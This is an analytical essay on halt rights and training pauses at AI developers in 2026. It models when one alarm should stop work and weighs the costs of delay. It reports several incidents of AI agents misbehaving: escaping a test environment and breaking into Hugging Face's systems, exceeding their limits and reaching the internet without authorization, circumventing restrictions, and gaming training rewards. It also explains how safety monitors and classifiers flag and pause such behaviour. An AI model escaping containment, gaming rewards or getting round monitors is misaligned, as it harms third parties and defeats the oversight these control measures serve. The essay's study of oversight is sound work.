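OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notice from regulators. Response teams then investigate the incident and contain it if necessary. An engineer can therefore start an inquiry, but the response teams are responsible for acting on it.

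In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI conceded that its rules needed to be clearer. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promises to clarify when staff should escalate a concern, who has to deal with it, and who has the power to stop a run or let it start again.

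In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their pauses, in which teams, company leaders or software had the power to stop work. The accounts don't mention a right for a single engineer to halt a training run on her own judgment, comparable to the right to stop work that the workers at Richmond had on paper.

### Thirty minutes to prove an alarm false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) contains the most specific halting rule. Software inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity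 unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof. At Richmond, a worker who wanted a shutdown had to persuade a manager that the leak was dangerous. Under OpenAI's rule, the manager would have had half an hour to show that it wasn't, and any remaining doubt would have favored stopping. The rule also makes it easier for staff to pause a run, because they are following a procedure, not defending a personal opinion.

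The arrangement resembles Toyota's cord, except that software pulls it. At Toyota, a single team leader can cancel a pull, but OpenAI pages three teams and doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. Suppose each team judges alerts independently, with the same error rates as the engineers in the halting model. If all three must agree that an alert is false before dismissing it, they will pause the work after 40% of false alerts and wrongly dismiss only 0.4% of real ones. If any one team can dismiss an alert, they will pause after only 0.4% of false alerts but dismiss 40% of real ones. The word "conclusively" suggests that OpenAI wants something closer to requiring all three to agree.

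*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but OpenAI says it expects staff to carry it out, so they could fail to do so. The activity also continues while they investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and teams then have another 30 minutes, so a misbehaving agent could have up to an hour. The company says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

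The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and all evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But the rule helps only with dangers that the software detects. An engineer worried about something else still has to persuade her colleagues, who have no deadline for answering her.

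### When the user can lift the pause

A month earlier, OpenAI had described a monitor with a much weaker power to stop work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got around its restrictions. The new monitor follows the whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm seems false.

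Here a single user can overrule the alarm, and that user wants the task finished. Overruling a correct alarm may harm someone else. A user who judged alarms as accurately as an engineer in the halting model would dismiss about one in six real alarms, and an impatient user would presumably dismiss more.

The weaker rule makes some sense for a single session, because a missed stop usually does less harm there than in a large training run. The user also knows what she asked the model to do, and the monitor may have misunderstood it. OpenAI has kept a similar arrangement for some customers. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, may have to review a paused action before the model continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

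Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its Claude models practice. The reviewers treated the warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Some environments reward cheating, and a model trained on them may learn to cheat elsewhere. The company doesn't say how often reviewers dismissed such warnings, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

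When a model tries to escape from a test, Anthropic uses a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) to block the attempt before it takes effect, end the task and then alert somebody. Anthropic therefore lets a single classifier halt a task without waiting for a person. Since companies run these evaluations thousands of times, wrongly ending one task does very little harm.

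### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped substantial pieces of work in 2026. The table lists the main cases, most of which the companies disclosed only afterward.

| When | Developer | What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI | Internal use of the long-running model | Unwanted behavior in limited use | Until new safeguards were ready |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Faults appearing faster than staff could review them | About a month |
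| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| August | OpenAI | Work on the Astra model that fell short of a new security standard | Test results and expert assessments | Until each piece of work met the standard |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unauthorized actions by Claude in outside tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
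| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents exceeding their limits | Until October 1 |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its security. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs paused. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum.

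OpenAI paused work on Astra, a model then awaiting release, because of test results. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Its own policy then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case of a written condition stopping work. The condition applies when testers can't exclude the danger, even if they haven't confirmed it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue.

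Reports differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. The Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in Teknisk Ukeblad, connects it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI cited a research model that had briefly gained limited internet access. Training resumed without access to the live internet, and OpenAI says this restriction will remain until safeguards improve. Teknisk Ukeblad adds that the company expects to need more pauses.

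Anthropic told Axios that its August pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company had already slowed some of its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing the model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and suspended work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

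The November delay was the largest of Anthropic's pauses. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, or later if it was still dissatisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the delay, according to Amodei's notes as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

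Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The post's author still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic's investor prospectus had mentioned it in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence about whether investors saw a ruinous cost, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day.

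### Did one alarmed person stop anything?

None of these accounts attributes a pause to one worried engineer. The companies mostly write "we decided" or "we paused". Anthropic's effort in April comes closest, but it was still led by a team with company-wide support. Anthropic says its security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

Not every pause followed an incident. Test results prompted the pause at Astra, and Anthropic made its April and November decisions to prevent trouble. But the companies interrupted the most training already under way in the pauses that did follow an incident, and stopping a run is harder than postponing one.

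OpenAI's own account describes a warning that did not halt work. In late May, an internal team saw an agent posting on an unauthorized message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the immediate fault, and evaluations resumed. The company began stopping those evaluations only on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first observation, when a security alert led it to investigate.

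OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Giving the team that noticed them the right to halt work might have helped, but only if the team had realized how serious the signals were, and OpenAI says that people did not yet understand the wider implications. People seem to have failed to act more because they lacked information than because each was waiting for someone else to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

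The public record may also omit stops that individuals make. Workers at Richmond often stopped small jobs, and an AI researcher's decision to cancel a minor run won't appear in a company announcement either. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many alarms staff raise, how many lead to a pause, and how many of those pauses turn out to be justified.

### When any developer can go ahead

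A right to halt AI work inside one company doesn't bind other companies. Any developer with enough chips and skill can do work that another has stopped, so the work can proceed if even one of them chooses to do it.

Suppose five developers are considering the same piece of bad work (V = −1), and each has one decision-maker who errs as often as an engineer in the single-group model. Each decision-maker wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 0.159 and stops with probability q = 0.841, so the chance that at least one developer does the work is 1 − q^5, or 58%.

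Now suppose that m of the developers each give halt rights to five people and adopt the one-may-stop rule. Such a developer does bad work only if all five people misjudge it, which has probability p^5, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance that somebody does the bad work is then

1 − (1 − p^5)^m × q^(5 − m).

When the work is good (V = +1), a developer goes ahead 42% of the time under the one-may-stop rule and 84% of the time with a single decision-maker.

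| Developers with a one-may-stop rule | Somebody does the bad work | Somebody does the good work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 93.5% |

When four developers have adopted the rule, almost all the remaining danger comes from the fifth. Its decision-maker goes ahead with bad work 15.9% of the time, and the other four together add about 0.03 percentage points. Even if each of those four gave a hundred people the right to halt work, the danger would barely fall. Persuading the fifth developer to adopt the rule would reduce the danger more than any of the earlier adoptions did.

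The bias toward stopping also mostly disappears when several companies could do the same work. Each of the four careful developers wrongly stops 58% of its own good work, but someone still does that work 98% of the time. The companies that stopped therefore bear the main loss, although society may get the benefit later.

A moderate rule that everyone adopts is better than a strict one that one developer refuses. If all five developers require two alarms out of five to halt work, at least one of them does the bad work 1.4% of the time and the good work 99.98% of the time. Both figures are worse when four developers are strict and the fifth leaves the decision to a single person.

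These results assume that the developers judge independently and that it makes no difference which of them does the work. Neither assumption holds exactly. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar tests, so they probably share some errors. Shared errors make the original problem smaller and the remedy less effective. If half the variance in everyone's errors comes from a shared cause, the chance that somebody does the bad work falls from 58% to 41% when each developer has one decision-maker, but rises slightly, from 16% to 17%, when four of them adopt the one-may-stop rule.

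### What competition changes

Competition is a bigger problem for the assumption of independent judgment. A developer that stops falls behind if its rivals continue, so its staff have a reason to judge the work favorably. Suppose this makes everyone who decides on the work or has the right to stop it overrate it by one unit. Bad work at V = −1 then looks neutral on average, and each person favors it half the time. With one decision-maker at each developer, at least one developer does the bad work 97% of the time. If four of the developers each give five people the right to stop it, the chance is still 56%.

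Competition also changes what developers can learn from each other. In the original model, a rival's decision to go ahead multiplies the odds that the work is good by 5.3. If fear of falling behind has inflated every developer's estimate by one unit, the same decision multiplies those odds by only about 2, because the rival would probably have gone ahead anyway. A rival's decision to stop multiplies the odds that the work is bad by about 22. A company that sees a competitor give up part of its lead should therefore ask what worried the competitor. If the competitor stopped partly to please regulators or investors, though, the decision is weaker evidence of danger.

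A developer that cared only about the common good would have another reason for caution. Its choice determines whether the work happens only if all the other developers have stopped, and their restraint suggests that the work is bad. But a developer thinking commercially focuses on the case where a rival is already going ahead, when stopping seems to lose money without preventing anything.

### Stopping only if the others stop

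Anthropic adopted much of this second argument in February 2026. Until then, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage dangerous models, to pause if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the revised policy no longer included this promise, although Anthropic said it would keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

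Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but it got neither. He also argued that a company that stopped training advanced models while others continued would lose credibility when it talked about risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, gave a different reason. He said the old commitments brought little safety and put pressure on staff to understate what a model could do in internal risk assessments, since a finding of danger could force the company to stop.

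The idea that one developer's restraint achieves little when others continue rests on the strong assumption that a second, third or fourth developer adds no further harm. Suppose there are five developers, each with one decision-maker, and each stops bad work whenever it recognizes it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does the work is 58%, and on average 0.8 of the five do it. If each instead agrees to stop only when all the others do, the chance that anybody starts is the same, but once one goes ahead, all five do, so the average rises to 2.9.

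For some dangers, it makes little difference if one developer stops while its rivals continue. If one company has already released a model that can help people build a weapon, a second such model may add little danger. But an accident during training or testing is a separate risk at each company. The break-in that led to OpenAI's pause came from OpenAI's own tests, and similar tests at Anthropic would have created another chance of a break-in. A developer that stops alone does reduce the danger of such accidents, even if every rival continues.

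Kaplan also thinks it matters which developer is ahead, because a company at the frontier can do safety research on the most advanced models and has more influence over regulation. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, V is higher when Anthropic does the work. But every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also objects that a careful company that races to stay in front induces others to race, even though its example may spread good practices.

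### The staff letter and the pauses that followed

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of advanced AI if necessary. Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

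The signatories want a collective decision to replace the one-may-proceed rule, under which any single developer can go on. Support from two leading companies is valuable, but a developer that hasn't joined them could still continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no endorsement from the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, or from their companies' official accounts.

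After the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without waiting for a government or for all their competitors, which seems to contradict the letter. But the pauses were partial, lasted only weeks, and happened at about the same time, which reduced the competitive loss to either company. Some people in the industry thought the letter had prompted the pauses, although both companies attributed them to their own incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

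On November 30, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition still matters, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes it to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic may also be starting with a short trial, since Amodei says he may lengthen the wait.

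### Outsiders with the power to stop

Amodei (2026) announced this rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. His proposals for legislation are mostly about requiring them to do so.

One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. WPXI describes their task as independently assessing safety practices, so they could raise an alarm but would have no right to halt work. Anthropic has already tried a limited version, in which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outside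 evaluators may notice a danger that staff have become used to, but the company still decides whether to act, and it loses time if it stops.

Under Amodei's plan, the government would have the power to block models. He wants the law to prevent the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous under his plan. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

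Suppose each of the five developers has one decision-maker, and they also need the approval of a regulator who is as accurate as each decision-maker and makes independent mistakes. The chance that somebody does the bad work falls from 58% to 9%, which is lower than when four developers adopt a one-may-stop rule by themselves. But the chance that somebody does the good work also falls, to 84%, because a regulator's mistaken refusal stops every developer, whereas a rival will usually do a good project that one company wrongly stops.

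## Whether extra stops are worth their cost

Whether a bias toward stopping is acceptable depends on the loss ratio, which is how many times worse it is to miss a needed stop than to make a wrongful one. In the halting model, if all five engineers had examined the run and good and bad runs were equally common, an alarm from just one of them justified a halt only when the loss ratio was above about 149.

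Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for AI work. Much of the debate about pausing AI is in effect about how large it is, and that depends on the kind of stop people have in mind.

### An hour, six weeks or forever

The harm done by a mistaken stop varies enormously with how long it lasts. An engineer might interrupt one run for an hour while somebody checks a strange result, which wastes some computing time if nothing is wrong. A company might go weeks without training its latest models, as OpenAI did in 2026, and that can use up part of its lead. If a company or a government ends a line of work indefinitely, everything the work would have produced is lost.

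Short stops also prevent less harm. An hour may be enough to discover that an AI agent has internet access it shouldn't have, but not to find out whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Missing a stop adds only the harm that the stop would have prevented, which may be much less than the run's total harm.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The simplest argument for accepting extra stops is that a company can restart a run it halted by mistake, whereas some disasters are permanent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI development as a whole. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, worries mainly that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than they are. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic situations only by slowing down,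 then refusing ever to slow down amounts to planning to die in those situations. He especially wants people to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow down later if the evidence of danger grows.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes an irreversible mistake made in 1954, when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Staff can usually halt an AI training run, but releasing a model for anyone to download is as irreversible as an explosion, because the developer can't recall the copies. The test also shows a limit of halt rights. Giving each designer a veto would probably not have prevented the accident, because the yield shocked them.

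The best reply is that stops can be hard to reverse too. Nick Bostrom, one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Each time the launch date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not necessarily if a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. The risk of a stop becoming permanent is therefore a serious concern for a worldwide ban, but a very small one for an engineer's one-hour halt.

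### What a stop can teach

A stop can also give people time to learn whether the work is dangerous. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. In a hypothetical example, a good run is worth $100 million, a bad run does $1 billion of damage, and 5% of runs are bad. A pause for testing costs $10 million, and the company abandons any run that fails the test.

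| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Abandon the run | $0 |
| Continue without checking | $45 million |
| Pause and use a perfect test | $85 million |
| Pause and use a test that catches 80% of bad runs and fails 10% of good ones | $65.5 million |
| Pause and use a test that catches 20% of bad runs and fails 10% of good ones | $35.5 million |
| Pause without testing, then continue | $35 million |

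Continuing has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it is better than abandoning the run. Pausing for a good test is better still, because the company avoids most of the damage. So an engineer can be right to stop a run that she thinks is probably fine. If the test then clears the run, her stop was wrongful only in the sense that the run was good all along.

But a pause with a poor test, or no test, is worse than carrying on. An engineer who asks for a stop should be able to say what somebody will check during it and which result would change the decision. If she can't, the argument from option value doesn't justify the stop.

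In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developers have a system that could become superintelligent, but they don't know whether launching it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a 99% risk or one of five levels in between. They work on safety and test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing each test equals the remaining risk. The best policy using these tests gives a better result than the best launch date fixed in advance in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%.

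In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let the developers launch sooner. In another, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

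Waiting to stop can also remove options. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If that is a serious possibility, planning to stop later is riskier than it looks. But this risk is mainly a reason to prepare the means of stopping, as Carlsmith recommends, and only sometimes a reason to stop today.

### Correcting for commercial pressure

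Carlsmith lists commercial pressure among the forces working against restraint. If this pressure makes engineers too willing to continue, extra stops could offset it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggested that the original curse may have offset excessive deference to authority.

In the halting model, the loss ratio that justifies stopping on a lone alarm falls from 149 to about 8 if pressure makes each of five engineers overrate a run by half a unit, which is half the size of a typical error. The ratio falls to 0.66 if they overrate the run by a full unit, and rises to about 3,800 if they are too cautious by half a unit.

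So a fairly small bias can determine whether extra stops are worthwhile, and nobody knows how large the bias is at any AI company, or whether it is the same on every team. It can also change over time. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists were once under strong pressure to conform but now win prizes for originality, so the curse may be more dangerous in science than it used to be. An AI company could become overcautious after an accident or a lawsuit, and letting anyone stop a run would then make that worse.

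The correction may also fall in the wrong places. Commercial pressure is probably greatest on the largest runs, and the workers at Chevron's Richmond refinery stopped small jobs readily but didn't shut down the crude unit. If engineers behave the same way, the one-may-stop rule will produce most of its extra stops where pressure is weak. That doesn't refute the argument, but it may be a reason to reduce the pressure directly, for example by giving some halt rights to people whose pay doesn't depend on the product.

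### People who die waiting

The main argument against extra stops is that people will die during the delay who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His calculations include only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint.

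In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching it now gives people more expected life than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

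Of course, developers could also wait until the technology is safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Bostrom finds that the launch date that gives people the most expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years from now, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. The formula gives the delays below. (Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4, apparently by mistake.)

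| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves little. In this model, the best delay generally gets longer if distant years count for less. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence is assumed to be much better.

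Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In many of its scenarios, they should finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says none of this implies a particular policy.

One weakness is the death rate of 2.5% a year, which comes from spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, but most deaths come late in life and much of the world's population is young. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of about 0.77%. Carlsmith uses 0.75% and suspects that Bostrom's rate is too high. If today's risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, putting Carlsmith's rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people now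 alive will rise as they age, but the short delays in the table are partly a result of how Bostrom spreads out the deaths.

Carlsmith would consider it a glaring moral omission to count only people who are already alive, and he redoes the comparison with humanity's survival in mind. He assumes that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk each year of ending or permanently ruining civilization. A year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.75 points if only people now alive count. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

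But counting future generations doesn't always favor a long delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the dangers of waiting, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith himself criticizes people who would hold AI back over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. A 1% risk can fall by only one percentage point, so before long another year of delay would reduce it too little to be worthwhile.

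In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than a younger person, yet he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic predicts that people will quote its calculations to support acceleration, even though the calculations leave out almost every moral and practical problem. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view.

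Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree mostly about pauses that last years. Both favor a pause of months or more when the danger is serious and safety research is progressing rapidly, and neither gives a reason to refuse an engineer an hour to check a result.

### The three stops against the ratio of 149

A rough calculation with their figures shows how much the length of a stop matters. Suppose that good work leads to a superintelligence that gives people the long lives Bostrom describes, and that a stop delays this for everyone by its full length. Suppose also that bad work kills everyone unless a stop gives staff time to repair the flaw. At Carlsmith's death rate, a wrongful stop of t years leads to the deaths of a fraction 0.0075t of all people, while a missed stop leads to the deaths of everyone. The loss ratio is therefore 1/(0.0075t).

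An indefinite stop has a different ratio, because nobody repairs the flaw and resumes the work. If there is no other route to superintelligence, stopping good work takes 1,360 years of expected life from each person, while stopping bad work saves only the 40 years each has left. The loss ratio is 40/1,360, or about 0.03, which is equivalent to Bostrom's 97% cut-off. Ending one line of work usually does less harm, since another may reach the same result later. The table includes a case where that takes five more years. All its figures are illustrative.

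| Stop | Deaths while waiting | Loss ratio if the stop certainly saves everyone from bad work | Loss ratio if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Chance needed for a ratio of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7,000 | 1.2 million | 1,200 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Six weeks | 7 million | 1,200 | 1.2 | 1 in 8 |
| Indefinite, another route takes five more years | 300 million | 27 | 0.03 | impossible |
| Indefinite, no other route | everyone now alive | 0.03 | 0.00003 | impossible |

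The chance in the last two columns is the chance that the bad work would otherwise kill everyone and that the stop would prevent it. If this chance is 1 in 1,000, a lone alarm among five easily justifies an hour's stop, but not a six-week stop, for which the ratio is too low by a factor of almost 130. For an indefinite stop, the ratio stays below 149 even if stopping bad work would certainly save everyone.

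The threshold of 149 rises to about 14,800 if only one run in a hundred is bad, and at one in 1,000 even an hour's stop is no longer worthwhile. But if the other four engineers never looked at the run, the threshold at those odds is only about 19, so an hour's stop is easily worthwhile again, though a six-week stop still isn't.

The example overstates the harm of stopping, because a halt at one company won't delay medical progress everywhere by the same amount. If rivals kept working and a six-week halt at one company delayed superintelligence by only a day, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to about 49. It would also rise if humanity's survival mattered more than the lives of people now alive. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% for the yearly risk to civilization, the chance needed to justify a six-week halt falls from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 58.

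### Research, warnings and blocked projects

The example leaves out other harms a stop can do, such as interrupting the research that makes AI safer. Bostrom assumes that once developers have the finished system to study, safety work at first reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year. Six weeks of that work would cut the risk by about 13%, compared with 0.6% at the slower rate of 5% a year. A stop that keeps researchers away from the system at this stage would take away their most productive weeks.

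A company can avoid much of this by halting training or release while safety research continues. Carlsmith wants any slowdown to leave room for research on real models, including research that AI systems carry out themselves. But safety research can't always continue, because some tests are themselves dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered evaluations as well as training.

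False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Under the one-may-stop rule, most stops would look pointless. If one run in a hundred is bad and five engineers can each stop it, about 98% of stops will be mistakes. That falls to about 95% if two of them must agree, and to about 75% with a majority vote.

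How much credibility people lose by stopping work mistakenly depends on how much each mistake harms others. Toyota's workers can pull the cord often without losing their colleagues' trust, because each mistaken pull does so little harm. An engineer whose mistaken stop delayed her company by six weeks would probably not be listened to the next time. A company can also lose trust by refusing to stop, if people later learn that it ignored a correct warning.

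Critics also object that vetoes block good projects. The damage could be greater than it appears, because a project that will lead to a major discovery may look like any other. Suppose one good project in a thousand is worth a thousand times as much as each of the rest. The average loss from permanently blocking a good project is then about twice what it would be without these rare successes, which roughly halves the loss ratio.

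Supporters of halt rights can reply that a temporary stop only delays a good project, and that another developer will often do what one company has abandoned, as in the earlier example of five developers. But if a veto covers the whole industry, no other developer can take over the project. The objection is therefore strongest against permanent vetoes that bind every developer.

### What rivals do in the meantime

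A stop of weeks or longer may not reduce the danger at all if other developers keep going. In an example from Carlsmith, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%, because the rival is less careful. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%.

Rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction if the rival holds back, while holding back adds 10 points if the rival rushes. To minimize that risk, your country should therefore hold back if the rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. Carlsmith uses the example to argue that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each side may prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, but they can still end up racing if each assumes the other will.

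Some competitors may not believe in the danger, and they would race regardless. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states, or concentrate power in whoever enforces it. These objections apply mainly to long stops across whole countries.

How far a rival can catch up depends on the length of the stop. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could draw level with a paused leader in a little over two years. In six weeks the requirement falls by only about 11%, so only a close competitor would catch up. Nobody would catch up during a one-hour stop. But Bostrom puts the current lead in AI at a small number of months, so a six-week stop could use up a good part of it.

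A lost lead could also matter more at some times than at others. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a lab that is a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply, the first lab to reach that point could end up effectively many years ahead. Stopping just before then would set a lab back unusually far, but it would also come just before the most dangerous stage of the work.

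Critics can't count both the full harm of delay and the full harm of falling behind against the same stop, because the medical benefits arrive almost on time if rivals carry on, and nobody falls behind if everyone stops. Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

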